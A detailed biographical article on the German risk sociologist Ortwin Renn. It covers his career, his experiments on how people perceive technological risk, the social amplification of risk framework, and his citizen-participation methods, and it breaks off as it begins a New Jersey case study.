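# Ortwin Renn: the career of a German risk sociologist

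## Training, posts and honours

Ortwin Renn, born in Schmidtheim in 1951, is a German social scientist who studies how people judge the risks of technology and how governments should make decisions about those risks. His work matters because governments have to decide even when specialists and the public disagree about which technologies are too dangerous, as they often do.

### Risk and technology assessment

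Engineers calculate risk with a formula. They list the harms that a technology could do, multiply the probability of each harm by its size, and add up the results:

*R* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the probability of one particular harm within, say, a year, and *c*₁ is the size of that harm, such as the number of deaths. The sum *R* is the technical risk. Suppose one factory has a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand. Both have a technical risk of 0.1 deaths a year, but many people would still rather live next to the factory with the smaller accidents.

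In *Man, Technology and Risk* (1981), Renn gave this formula as the scientist's answer to the question of what risk is, but denied that it would do for questions about why people accept or reject a technology. Even as a scientific answer, the formula has difficulties. Deaths, injuries and damaged property can't be added up until somebody values them on a common scale, and Renn himself wrote of "valuations of possible consequences". The probabilities are also a problem. Renn and Erwin Münch discussed the limits of such estimates in a 1981 essay, which Grunwald, Krings and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Back to the Roots*, a collection of early German texts on technology assessment in English translation. Probabilities rest on large numbers of events. Road deaths happen often enough for statisticians to count them, but for a kind of accident that has happened once or never, a calculated probability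 is not a forecast. Günter Wiswede, one of the two professors who reviewed Renn's doctorate, wrote in a foreword to the 1981 book that nobody can calculate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of.

Risk perception is how people without specialist training judge a danger. They may know roughly how many people it kills and still judge it by other things, such as whether they chose to expose themselves to it or have any control over it.

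Risk acceptance is the actual willingness of a person or population to live with a risk. Wiswede described it as a weighing of benefits against harms, in which each person decides how much each one counts. Acceptance can differ from how dangerous people think the risk is. A smoker may think cigarettes very dangerous and still smoke, while residents may think a power station fairly safe but vote against it because they see no use for the electricity. A survey can measure how many people are willing to accept a risk, but it cannot show by itself that they ought to.

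Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely consequences to inform decisions about it. The United States Congress set up an office for such studies under an act of 1972 and closed it in 1995, and the German parliament decided in 1989 to have its own. Grunwald and colleagues call risk the backbone of the field, since an assessor's main job is to find unintended harms. The sociologist Gotthard Bechmann pointed out a problem with this job in another text in their collection. If a warning prevents a harm, nobody can show that the harm would otherwise have happened, and if decision-makers ignore the warning and the harm occurs, the warning was useless.

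In an early chapter on the field's methods, from 1982, Renn compared cost-benefit analysis with voting, citizen participation, formal weighing procedures and scenarios. Grunwald and colleagues also reprint this chapter. Most of his later work involved these methods in some form.

### Studies and doctorate

Renn was a student from 1970 to 1978. Kyoto University's *CV* of Renn, which runs to 2023, lists his subjects as sociology, economics and journalism. The Research Institute for Sustainability's staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Ortwin Renn*, lists economics, sociology and social psychology. He may have studied all four.

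Renn received his doctorate in social psychology from the University of Cologne in 1980, *summa cum laude*, the highest grade. The degree was a Dr. rer. pol., which German faculties of economics and social science confer. By then he had worked for two years at the federal nuclear research centre at Jülich, west of Cologne, and his thesis was part of a larger project there on how the public judges technological risks, above all nuclear energy. Wiswede and the sociologist Erwin K. Scheuch reviewed the thesis. The centre published the project's full results in six volumes, of which *Man, Technology and Risk* is the short version. Wiswede called it probably the best-founded study of its subject at the time, but he had already passed Renn's thesis, so his praise was not fully independent.

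### Posts

The dates below follow Kyoto University's CV of Renn, except where a document written closer to the event has a different date. DIALOGIK is a non-profit company in Stuttgart that studies and runs citizen participation. ZIRN was a research unit at the University of Stuttgart for risk and sustainable technology, and IASS was the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies in Potsdam.

| Years | Institution | Post |
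|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | Federal nuclear research centre, Jülich | Social scientist |
| 1986–1992 | Clark University, Massachusetts | Associate professor of environment, technology and society |
| 1988–1990 | Center for Technology, Environment and Development, Clark University | Acting director |
| 1992–1993 | ETH Zurich | Visiting professor of environmental sciences |
| 1993–2003 | Baden-Württemberg technology assessment centre, Stuttgart | Member of the board of directors; chair from 1999 |
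| 1994–2021 | University of Stuttgart | Professor of environmental sociology and technology assessment |
| Since June 2003 | DIALOGIK, Stuttgart | Co-founder and managing director |
| 2005–2012 | ZIRN, University of Stuttgart | Director |
| 2008–2022 | University of Stavanger, Norway | Adjunct professor of integrated risk analysis |
| Since 2009 | Beijing Normal University | Affiliate professor of risk governance |
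| 2012–2016 | Center for Interdisciplinary Risk and Innovation Research, University of Stuttgart | Director |
| 2013–2016 | University of Stuttgart | Dean of economics and social sciences |
| 1 February 2016 – 31 December 2022 | IASS, Potsdam | Scientific director |

Renn spent seven years abroad between his posts in Jülich and Stuttgart. From 1994 onwards he held several posts at once. In 2014, for example, he held the Stuttgart chair, was dean of the faculty, directed both a university research centre and DIALOGIK, and had visiting posts in Norway and China.

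Sources give different dates for Renn's directorships of DIALOGIK and ZIRN. An older CV, Tongji University's *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Ortwin Renn*, dates the DIALOGIK post from 2005 and the ZIRN post from 2003. The best source is an article from December 2005, when both bodies were new. In *Zur Gründung des interdisziplinären Forschungsschwerpunkts „Risiko und Nachhaltige Technikentwicklung“*, Renn, Schweizer and Weimer-Jehle (2005) wrote that DIALOGIK was founded in June 2003, while the state's technology assessment centre was closing down, and that ZIRN started in 2005. About a hundred guests attended ZIRN's opening on 27 June 2005. The European Directory of Marine Organisations' entry *DIALOGIK non-profit research institute for communication and cooperation research* also dates the company from June 2003 and names Hans-Peter Meister as the other founder. The older CV therefore seems to have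 swapped the two years. The Kyoto version corrects the date for DIALOGIK but still gives 2003 for ZIRN.

Renn kept his Stuttgart chair when he took up the Potsdam directorship. The institute's press release, IASS (2016), described the professorship as a post he had held "prior to his appointment", which reads as if he had given it up, but according to the Research Institute for Sustainability he continued as a full professor until he retired. Kyoto University's CV dates his retirement to 2021, so he held both posts for more than five years.

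The University of Waterloo's *Member Highlight of the Affordable Energy for Humanity* (14 March 2025), the most recent profile of Renn, describes him as professor emeritus at Stuttgart and a director of DIALOGIK. The Research Institute for Sustainability, the successor to IASS, lists him as an affiliate scholar and names Rainer Kuhn and Agnes Lampke as his fellow directors at DIALOGIK. According to *Shaping technological change*, from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, since leaving his Potsdam post he has also led a project on public communication about new technology with the academy's president, Jan Wörner.

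The Waterloo profile also lists Renn as a current adjunct professor at Stavanger, but this is probably out of date. The profile's wording is very close to the opening summary of the Kyoto CV, and the dated list of posts in that CV shows him retiring from Stavanger in 2022. None of these records gives an end date for the Beijing post.

### Academies and honours

Renn belongs to three of the main German academies. The Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, admitted him to its section for economics and empirical social sciences on 24 January 2018, according to its register of new members, *Neugewählte Mitglieder 2018*. He is also a member of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities and of acatech, where he has sat on the board. Kyoto University's CV of Renn also lists the European Academy of Sciences and Arts and a Chinese academy for disaster reduction and emergency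 management.

The main honours are these:

| Year | Honour |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Outstanding Publication Award, American Sociological Association (section for environment and technology) |
| 2004 | Fellow, American Association for the Advancement of Science |
| 2005 | Fellow, Society for Risk Analysis |
| 2007 | Distinguished Achievement Award, Society for Risk Analysis |
| 2009 | Honorary doctorate, ETH Zurich |
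| 2011 | Honorary professorship, Technical University of Munich |
| 2012 | Best article of the year in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Society for Risk Analysis |
| 2013 | Federal Cross of Merit First Class, Federal Republic of Germany |
| 2017 | Outstanding Research Award, Society for Integrated Disaster and Risk Management |
| 2019 | Order of Merit, State of Baden-Württemberg |
| 2020 | Honorary doctorate, Mid Sweden University |
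| 2023 | Kjell Andersson Award, for social science and humanities research on ionising radiation |

The Society for Risk Analysis, the international association of risk researchers, appears three times among Renn's honours. He was president of its European branch in 1998 and of the whole society in 2013–2014, so the honorary doctorates and the two orders of merit are better evidence of his standing outside risk research. He also took third place in a national competition for the best university instructor in 2012.

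One date in the table, for the Baden-Württemberg honour, is uncertain. Kyoto University's CV gives 2019 in its summary but 2018 in its list of awards, where the honour has a slightly different name. The University of Stuttgart's *Prof. Dr. Ortwin Renn*, a profile written while he was still director in Potsdam, gives 2019 and is closer to the event, so 2019 is the safer choice. The state could conceivably have honoured him twice, but a mistake is more likely, since both descriptions single out scientific service to public policy or to the state.

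Kyoto University's CV of Renn lists 30 monographs, 25 edited volumes, more than 350 articles and 34 committee reports. The Tongji version, which stops at 2017, has the same numbers, so nobody seems to have updated the count in the following six years, and the true totals are probably higher. The number of committee reports is unusual for a sociologist and reflects how much of his work he did for governments and public bodies. Between the two versions, his h-index on Google's count rose from 64 to 90, which means that 90 of his publications had at least 90 citations each. The best known of his publications in English is *Risk Governance* (2008). Its title is Renn's term for the whole process by which public bodies, firms, experts and citizens identify, assess, judge, manage and communicate risks.

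Renn's latest recorded honour is the Kjell Andersson Award of 2023, which recognised research on radiation and society, a subject he had begun working on at Jülich 45 years earlier. The Waterloo profile of March 2025 lists no later honour.

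## Measuring how people judge technological risk

When Renn arrived at Jülich in 1978, West Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for several years. Engineers calculated that its technical risk was small, but many people rejected it anyway. In Renn's summary of the polls from 1976 to 1978, about 25% of the population were clear opponents, 30% were supporters and 45% wavered. He wanted to find out what people considered when they judged a risk, since they evidently took more into account than the engineers' calculations.

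### Starr and Fischhoff

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, had tried to infer risk acceptance from past behaviour. In 1969 he sorted risks that society already lived with into voluntary and involuntary ones, and compared the losses with the benefits. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. The inference works only if people have agreed to the risks they live with. Under his method, someone who keeps a dangerous job because there is no other in town would count as having accepted the danger.

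The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues directly asked several groups, including students and members of a women's club, about 30 sources of risk. Participants estimated the yearly deaths from each source and said how society should deal with it. Some rated only the benefits and others only the risks. People overestimated rare, dramatic causes of death and underestimated everyday ones. They also tended to rate activities as less risky if they considered them voluntary.

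Renn borrowed many of these questions to compare German answers with American ones. But in his doctoral thesis, *Wahrnehmung und Akzeptanz technischer Risiken*, he objected that such surveys measure people's underlying judgements only indirectly, through what they say. He therefore added two experiments, in which he could change one feature of a risk and observe the effect.

### The capsules and the poisoned water

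The 37 participants in the capsule experiment had answered a newspaper advertisement for a drug test. Each found three identical packaged vitamin capsules on the desk. A man in a white coat, posing as a doctor, told them that his company had developed three fast-dissolving coatings: one slightly radioactive, one containing bacteria and one with a ring of heavy metal. He assured them that the amounts were harmless and swallowed all three capsules himself. Nineteen participants then each chose a capsule, while the experimenter assigned capsules to the other 18. After 15 minutes, everyone filled in a questionnaire about any discomfort.

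Five of the 19 who had chosen their capsule reported discomfort, compared with 11 of the 18 who had not. The capsules were all the same, so their contents can't explain the difference. Only three of the 19 chose the "radioactive" capsule, although it lay in the middle, the position that people in a trial run had favoured when they thought the capsules were identical.

Renn took this as the first experimental support for the idea that people tolerate a risk better when they take it voluntarily. He cautioned that discomfort is only one part of acceptance and that others should repeat the test. People with a free choice could also avoid the coating that worried them most, so they may have felt better because their capsule frightened them less, not because they had chosen it. Complaints were more common in the assigned group for each of the three coatings, which counts against this explanation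 but does not rule it out, because different people may fear different coatings. The groups for each coating were also tiny.

The poisoned water experiment kept the technical risk constant and varied its form. Renn asked 38 pupils, aged 17 on average, to imagine a town of 7,260 people where a deadly poison sometimes enters the groundwater. The town could afford one of four equally priced warning systems. With any of them, 33 people would die in an average year.

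| Warning system | Failures | Deaths per failure | Pupils choosing it for themselves | Pupils choosing it as town councillors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central detector | Once in 220 years | 7,260 | 8 | 10 |
| Ten local detectors | Once in 19 years | 627 | 5 | 7 |
| Automatic detector in each house | 11 a year | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Detector in each house, checked daily by the owner | About 11 a year, if half the owners are careful | 3 | 15 | 9 |

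Only about 15% of the pupils gave all four systems the same risk rating. To check whether the rest had been unable to do the arithmetic, Renn gave 12 other pupils the same figures but described every system as a central detector. Ten of them worked out within ten minutes that the risks were equal. The original pupils seem to have hardly calculated, and to have read the numbers as descriptions of different kinds of danger (one great disaster or many small ones).

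Their choices also depended on whom they were choosing for. Fifteen pupils wanted the detector they could check themselves, but only nine would have voted for it as councillors, apparently because they did not trust their neighbours to check theirs. Each resident had the same chance of dying under all four systems, but several pupils argued that household detectors were fairer because everyone would carry the same risk.

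An extra question tested how people understand backup systems. The pupils could buy one valve that failed once in 100 years or two cheaper valves that each failed once in 12 years. If the failures are independent, the probability that both cheaper valves fail in the same year is 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 144, so the pair is safer. Twenty-seven of the 38 pupils chose the single valve. Nuclear reactors rely on such backups for safety, so people who add the chances of failure instead of multiplying them will think a reactor much less safe than its engineers do.

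Renn called the water experiment a quasi-experiment and warned against generalising from it. The pupils were answering something like a school test about an invented town, and the order of the questions affected some of their answers.

### Interviews on twelve risk sources

Renn's team then interviewed 200 people in Jülich and Kerpen, two towns in North Rhine-Westphalia. According to the record of the published report, *Perception and acceptance of technological risk sources. Vol. 2* (1981), they selected people by quota rather than at random. The 12 risk sources included smoking, heroin, skiing, X-rays, pesticides, coal and nuclear energy.

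One hundred of these people estimated the losses in an ordinary year from each of the twelve sources and from household accidents in general. Their estimates of deaths followed the official figures fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78 on a logarithmic scale (1 would be a perfect correlation). As in the American studies, they underestimated the highest figures and overestimated the lowest. They put deaths from smoking at about 16,600 a year, against an official figure of 99,000, and deaths from skiing at 130, against about 20.

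They did much worse at estimating deaths in an especially bad year. The correlation fell to 0.39, which could easily be chance with only 13 items. For nuclear energy, they expected about 672,000 deaths in such a year, more than 2,000 times their estimate for an ordinary one. Renn's comparison figure was 2,800, but it came from risk studies rather than counted deaths, because no reactor accident on that scale had happened. The gap therefore shows that the public disagreed with the experts, not necessarily that the public was wrong.

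The most important result was that people could know roughly how many deaths a source caused and give that knowledge almost no weight when judging it. Each person also rated the balance of benefit and harm for every source, from −3 to +3. If people judged risks as engineers do, those who expected more deaths from a source should have given it a worse rating. Renn ran 572 correlations, using deaths, injuries, property damage and combinations of them, and found no more significant results than chance would produce.

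Other things mattered far more. Renn singled out five:

- the consequences people expected for themselves and those close to them
- the consequences they expected for health, safety and freedom in general
- whether they could influence the risk personally
- whether it could cause a catastrophe
- how willing they were to take risks at all

Together these accounted for between 44% and 72% of the variation in ratings, depending on the source. Voluntariness and catastrophic potential affected ratings mainly when a source was extreme in that respect, as smoking was for voluntariness and nuclear energy for catastrophe. For most sources, people relied on their specific beliefs about how the source would benefit or harm them. Renn concluded that no single formula could predict the acceptance of every technology, which was also an argument against Starr's thresholds.

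Renn also objected to the American work on statistical grounds. Fischhoff's group often analysed the average answer for each risk source instead of individual answers. When Renn did the same, six variables predicted the average ratings perfectly to two decimal places. He recognised this as an artefact. Averaging removes the disagreements between people, and six variables can closely fit a dozen or fewer averages even if they don't explain how people judge risk.

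According to Grunwald and colleagues, this American style of research entered German technology assessment with the 1981 essay by Münch and Renn. They add that research on technology acceptance in that field is still based mainly on studies of individual risk perception.

### The nuclear survey

Between March and September 1979 the team questioned 503 people in five towns about nuclear energy. Jülich had a research centre, Beverungen was near a working power station, and Hamm and Kalkar had reactors under construction. Kerpen had no nuclear plant and served as a comparison. The main question was how people would vote in a referendum on building more nuclear facilities.

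| Town | Continue building (%) | Stop building (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jülich | 58 | 21 | 15 |
| Kerpen | 51 | 37 | 9 |
| Kalkar | 47 | 30 | 16 |
| Beverungen | 44 | 35 | 18 |
| Hamm | 31 | 39 | 25 |
| All five | 46 | 33 | 16 |

The rest would not have voted. Many supporters were uneasy. People who thought nuclear energy economically necessary tended to vote for it even if they considered it dangerous, so their acceptance of the risk did not match their perception of it. Opponents had more consistent views and were more willing to act on them. On a scale from 0 to 30, where signing a petition counted as 5 and joining a demonstration as 15, opponents averaged 12.8 and supporters 6.6.

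Many opponents also believed that they had already lost. Asked about energy in the year 2000, 52% of all respondents expected nuclear energy to be the most important source, but only 25% wanted it to be. Solar energy was the first choice of 35%, but only 5% expected it to be the most important source. Renn warned that this gap between wishes and expectations could lead to apathy or violent revolt, and that it was wrong to think the conflict had passed its peak.

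On 28 March 1979, while the interviews in Jülich were under way, there was a serious accident at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so Renn could compare 50 people questioned before it with 49 questioned afterwards. The share with a positive attitude to nuclear energy fell from 40% to about 25%, mostly because mild supporters became neutral, but the sample was too small for the fall to be statistically significant. Across the five towns, 35% said that the accident had made them more negative, and only 8% said much more negative. More than three quarters thought that the same thing could happen in Germany, so trust in German engineering did not explain the limited change.

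### Could a nuclear centre study its own acceptance?

A nuclear research centre has an interest in why people reject nuclear power, and its findings might help the industry persuade them. Renn raised this problem himself in the introduction to *Man, Technology and Risk*. He wrote that during a political conflict, people often use social research to justify what they already think or to give their own side arguments, and he denied intending either. To keep his own attitudes out of the interpretation, he said, he had analysed only how respondents perceived risks and formed attitudes, "without any attempt at evaluation or criticism of the responses".

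That is a reasonable safeguard against one kind of bias, but a researcher can also introduce bias by choosing the question and the standard of comparison. Renn asked more about why the public departed from expert estimates than about why experts relied on them, and he treated the experts' figures as closer to reality, which is defensible but not neutral. Wiswede called this comparison "highly problematic" in the foreword, because experts in the field had often been wrong and often disagreed. Wiswede wrote that Renn knew of the objection but kept the standard because otherwise lay perceptions and expert calculations would have had equal standing.

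The findings were not especially convenient for the industry. If people already know roughly how many deaths to expect and don't base their judgement on it, an advertising campaign about low accident figures will achieve little. Renn recommended that supporters and opponents discuss the consequences of nuclear energy instead. He also reported that, in the higher social classes, opponents knew more about the subject than supporters did, which hardly fits the idea that opposition comes from ignorance.

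On a credibility scale from 1 (high) to 4 (none), opponents gave professors at nuclear research centres 1.88, the same as university scientists. They gave scientists in citizens' action groups 2.18 and company directors 3.32. Opponents therefore apparently trusted the centre's employees, although respondents who knew who was running the survey may have given more favourable ratings out of politeness.

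### Social amplification of risk

The Jülich studies dealt mostly with individual psychology, so they could not explain why the same accident caused lasting alarm in one country and not in another. Renn had noticed that after the Three Mile Island accident, opinion turned clearly against nuclear energy in the United States and Sweden, while in France and West Germany support dipped and then recovered. In 1981 he wrote that nobody had a theory to explain the difference.

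At Clark University, Renn worked with the geographer Roger Kasperson on the social amplification of risk. The group first applied the idea to disputes over where to put nuclear waste, in the conference paper *Radioactive wastes and the social amplification of risk* (Kasperson, Emel and colleagues, 1987). *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) presented a general version, intended to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous social effects. Slovic, whose questionnaires Renn had drawn on at Jülich, was one of the 1988 paper's eight authors.

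Renn and his colleagues took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where each transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens others and passes on a changed message. Social amplification of risk starts with an event, such as an accident or a report of pollution. News of it reaches "amplification stations": scientists, government agencies, journalists, activist groups, or friends and colleagues. People at each station notice only part of the information. They interpret it, attach values to it, check their view against that of their group, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act on it, then pass on their own version.

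What people do next has secondary effects. They may stop buying a product, avoid moving to a town, or demand new laws. Insurance becomes more expensive, and distrust may spread to other technologies. These effects can set off further reactions and may change the physical danger, for example by leading to better safety equipment. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, compares them to ripples that can travel far beyond the original event.

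Three Mile Island was the group's main example. Mechanical faults started the accident, and the operators' errors made it much worse. For days experts disagreed in public about whether gas in the reactor might explode. Pregnant women left the area on official advice, thousands of other people chose to leave, and the news media covered the accident intensely. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that nobody was likely to die from the radioactivity released. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation of the nuclear industry, stronger opposition to it and less use of reactors worldwide. It may also have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. A technical risk calculation that counted only deaths would have left out nearly all of these effects.

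The process can also make a risk seem smaller. The paper's examples included radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which killed many people but caused little public concern. The process can also begin while scientists are still assessing a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that was also present in the fumes from leaded petrol. The agency knew that the fumes were a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and drinking water because the public was worried about them. As a result, journalists and politicians heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about the air.

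### The test and the critics

Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and said it was too early to tell whether it could predict anything. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) presented a large test of the framework in an article also titled *The social amplification of risk*. They argued that psychological studies had identified the features of a risk that people care about, but not why people attend to some of them and ignore others.

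The test covered 128 hazard events in the United States. The researchers compared the physical damage from each event with the amount of press coverage, ordinary people's perception of the risk, the public response, and the economic and political effects. Press coverage was roughly in proportion to the physical damage, but the number of people exposed to a hazard influenced perception and protest more than the number killed or injured. Blame also influenced them, especially when people thought that a company or agency had managed the risk badly. The result fits the Jülich finding that deaths alone do not determine how people judge a risk. A weakness is that the figures for public response and wider effects came largely from people's judgements rather than records of protests or financial losses, and someone who finds an event alarming may well rate all its effects as large.

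Two critics had replied to the framework as soon as it appeared. The anthropologist Steve Rayner disliked the comparison with an amplifier. An amplifier starts with a true signal, so the metaphor suggests that experts measure a true risk, which society then distorts. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, worried that the framework would direct attention to exaggerated risks and that officials would take it as a reason to calm the public.

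"The Social Amplification of Risk: A Conceptual Framework" (1988) answers each of these points. It denies that there is any "true" risk as opposed to a socially distorted one, and defends the metaphor only as a useful aid to thinking. It also describes amplification as a corrective that makes society notice harms technical assessments leave out, and gives radon and smoking as cases where the public reacts too little.

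The answer to Rip is the better of the two, although most of the article does concern strong reactions. Rayner's objection is harder to answer because saying that people have amplified a risk requires a standard to compare their reaction with, and in practice the authors used the experts' assessment. Kasperson was still doing so in 2012, when he introduced the subject as strong public concern about events that experts consider relatively minor. Renn had used the same standard at Jülich.

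Researchers still found the framework useful, and Renn also used it to study risk communication. The abstract of *Risk communication and the social amplification of risk* (1991) describes a shift from asking what risk means to different communities towards asking how they exchange information about it.

Psychologists have since tested part of that exchange in the laboratory. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a risk and had them pass it along a chain, each person writing a message for the next. The messages became more negative along the chain, particularly for dreaded risks such as nuclear power. Showing people the original information again did not correct this. The experiment is good evidence that amplification can happen between ordinary people without journalists or activists. It does not test the later stages that distinguish the framework from a theory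 of rumour, in which companies lose business and governments change the law.

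## Organising citizen participation

In 1982 the Federal Ministry of Research and Technology asked the Jülich group to find out which energy policy Germans would prefer once they had heard the evidence and the arguments. A survey like the one Renn's team had conducted in 1979 could not show this, because respondents had answered with whatever they happened to know about energy. Renn led the new study, and for its last and largest stage he borrowed a method from Peter Dienel of the University of Wuppertal.

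### Planning cells and four energy paths

Dienel had developed the planning cell in the early 1970s. A cell is a group of about 25 randomly chosen citizens, released from work with pay, who study a policy question for a few days and recommend an answer. Organisers call the members "value consultants" and pay them a fee, partly to show that the work is serious. Towns had already used cells for local planning. Cologne, for example, had asked some cells to review plans for renewing a central district. Energy was a harder test because organised groups had been fighting over it for years.

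The options came from a commission of the German parliament. Its seven members of parliament and eight outside experts included both supporters and opponents of nuclear power. In 1980 the commission described four "paths" for the country's energy supply up to 2030. All four assumed the same economic growth and were meant to give consumers the same comfort.

Before the cells met, the team asked interest groups what mattered to them in an energy system. Renn lists nine groups in *Decision analytic tools*, including the Catholic Church, the Federation of German Industries, a power plant manufacturer and a nature protection society. A federation of environmental citizens' groups declined to take part. The analysts arranged each group's answers in a "value tree", with general values at the top and specific concerns below. The Catholic tree, for example, included poverty, obedience and celibacy.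 They then merged the trees into one with more than 100 items, and one politician who saw the list complained that "too much is too much". No group had to give anything up, because each could assign a weight of zero to items it thought irrelevant.

For the cells, the team reduced the list to eight main criteria: cost, security of supply, the national economy, the environment, health and safety, and social, political and international effects. It rated each path on a scale from −2 to +2 and had one supporter and one opponent of nuclear energy check every rating. The handbook for participants recorded their disagreements. Seventeen experts also met for two days to judge the most disputed effects. A separate expert survey went badly because some experts gave very wide ranges to be safe and others changed their minds drastically, so the team fell back on what Renn called an "educated guess".

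Between June 1982 and March 1983, 24 cells met in seven municipalities, each for four days. Albrecht, Kotte and colleagues, in *Sozialverträgliche Energieversorgung*, an article of which Renn was a co-author, describe the programme. Participants looked at how their own town heated its buildings, heard lectures, watched films on solar and nuclear energy, and listened to a debate between party politicians. Few read the handbook closely, and most opened it only to settle an argument. Each participant then judged the paths in four steps:

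1. Rank the eight criteria, once on the first day and again on the last.
2. Give each criterion a weight.
3. Rate every path on every criterion from −2 to +2.
4. Name the best path and a second choice, and write down the reasons for the decision.

With about 25 people in each cell, roughly 600 took part. The published chart of their votes covers 419 of them.

| Path | Main idea | Nuclear energy after 2000 | First choice (%) |
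|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More fossil and nuclear energy to meet rising demand | Yes, much more | 3 |
| 2 | Nuclear energy combined with some energy saving | Yes | 41.5 |
| 3 | As much fossil fuel as path 2, with energy saving in place of nuclear power | No | 39.5 |
| 4 | Maximum energy saving and renewable energy, little fossil fuel | No | 16 |

Path 2 narrowly won, but the two non-nuclear paths together had a majority of 55.5%.

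### Why votes and scores differed

The team also calculated which path each participant ought to have preferred, judging by that person's own answers. For each path it multiplied the participant's rating on every criterion by the weight of that criterion and added up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₈*r*₈

Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first criterion and *r*₁ is the path's rating on it. Renn, Stegelmann and colleagues (1984) called the result surprising in *An empirical investigation of citizens' preferences among four energy scenarios*. More than 40% of participants gave their highest score to the "most antinuclear, soft energy scenario". That description fits path 4, but only 16% voted for it.

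An invented example shows how this can happen. To keep it short, it has three criteria instead of eight and compares only two paths.

| Criterion | Weight | Rating of path 2 | Rating of path 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and health | 0.5 | −1 | +2 |
| Security of supply | 0.3 | +1 | −1 |
| Cost | 0.2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.0** | **+0.5** |

Path 4 scores highest on this participant's own figures, but the participant may still vote for path 2, perhaps because the stated weights were not the real ones. With weights of 0.3 for environment and health, 0.4 for supply and 0.3 for cost, path 2 would score +0.4 and path 4 −0.1.

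Renn's *Decision Making in Energy Policies with Conflicting Interests* (1986) gives four explanations. People didn't like to admit how much prosperity mattered to them, in case they seemed selfish. Many also felt that no environmental benefit could make up for a path that did badly on all the economic criteria, whereas a weighted sum always lets a good rating compensate for a bad one. Others did not believe the commission's assumption that all four paths would work, and some voted as the politicians they trusted had recommended.

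The third explanation has good support, because participants often called paths 3 and 4 unrealistic in their written reasons. The evidence for the fourth is less direct. Older people and Christian Democrat voters chose path 2 more often than average, but hardly anyone mentioned a party or an opinion leader when explaining their choice.

Using the average ratings, Renn found that path 3 scored best whichever participant's weights he applied. This is compatible with the 1984 result, because path 4 may have had many enthusiasts but also many participants who thought it economically harmful, and their low ratings would have lowered its average.

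Path 3 was also the easiest compromise, since 75% of participants made it their first or second choice. About 86% of those who voted for path 2 thought path 3 better in some respects, usually for the environment and health. Albrecht and colleagues therefore concluded that path 3 would probably offend the values of fewer groups than path 2, if it was technically and economically possible. But in *Public perceptions of the future of nuclear energy*, Renn concluded from the same study that Germans would accept a moderate expansion of nuclear power if the industry could solve its waste problem and show that its electricity was cheap. Both conclusions are defensible, so a government could have used the study to support either policy. The cells met before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and few participants at the time worried much about reactor accidents.

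Participants ranked the criteria in almost the same order after four days of teaching as before, with health and the environment at the top. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the information hardly altered anyone's basic attitude to nuclear energy. Supporters welcomed the calculations of accident risk, while opponents saw them as an attempt to play down the danger. Many participants also misunderstood a probability of one in ten million to mean that the accident would happen in ten million years' time. Renn thought, however, that the cells had changed some specific beliefs, especially about reactor safety and nuclear waste.

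### Cooperative discourse

The energy study became the model for cooperative discourse, Renn's three-step procedure in which interest groups supply criteria, experts supply facts and randomly chosen citizens judge the options. Renn, Webler and colleagues (1993) set out the full procedure in *Public Participation in Decision Making*, which Dienel co-wrote. Dienel's planning cell became the third step, and Renn's main additions were the first two.

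In the first step, analysts build value trees with the interest groups, as they had at Jülich. In the second, the research team turns the criteria into things that experts can measure or estimate, and the interest groups check the result. Experts then rate every option in a "Group Delphi". They split into groups of three or four, and each group fills in the same questionnaire. The groups whose answers are furthest from the median have to defend them in front of everyone. The organisers then reshuffle the groups and repeat the exercise until the answers stop changing. A Group Delphi takes a day or two, whereas an ordinary Delphi survey, which keeps its experts anonymous, can take months. It also shows whether experts disagree about the evidence or have misunderstood each other.

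In the third step, one or more citizen panels spend three to five days hearing witnesses, weighing the criteria and writing recommendations. The organisers calculate weighted scores only to help participants notice and think about any conflict between the scores and their overall judgement. The final recommendation is based on that judgement, so a participant like the one in the example may still prefer path 2 after seeing the scores.

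| Group | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Interest groups | Name criteria, suggest likely effects, appear as witnesses | Rate the options or set the final weights |
| Experts | Estimate how each option performs on each criterion | Decide how much one criterion matters against another |
| Citizens | Add criteria, change or add options, set weights, recommend | Delete an interest group's criterion or bind the government |
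| Sponsoring authority | Suggest options, give evidence | Take part in the panel's decision |

Renn and colleagues did not let interest groups set the weights because they expected the groups to choose whatever weights made their favourite option win. Experts were also excluded, because knowing a policy's effects does not give them special authority to decide which effects matter most.

The research team has no vote, but it has considerable influence because it chooses whom to interview, merges the value trees, turns words such as "social justice" into indicators and drafts the citizens' report. The groups must approve these drafts, which limits the team's influence, although few people will notice what a draft has left out. The procedure also assumes that people can agree on criteria before they discuss the options. But in a long dispute, most groups already know which option they want and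 can choose criteria that favour it.

### New Jersey and Aargau

The first American trial went wrong almost at once. It concerned a Rutgers University plan to spread sewage sludge on an experimental farm in Hunterdon County, New Jersey, to study its use as fertiliser. In 1988 the state's Department of Environmental Protection commissioned Renn's group at Clark University to find out under what conditions residents would accept the project.

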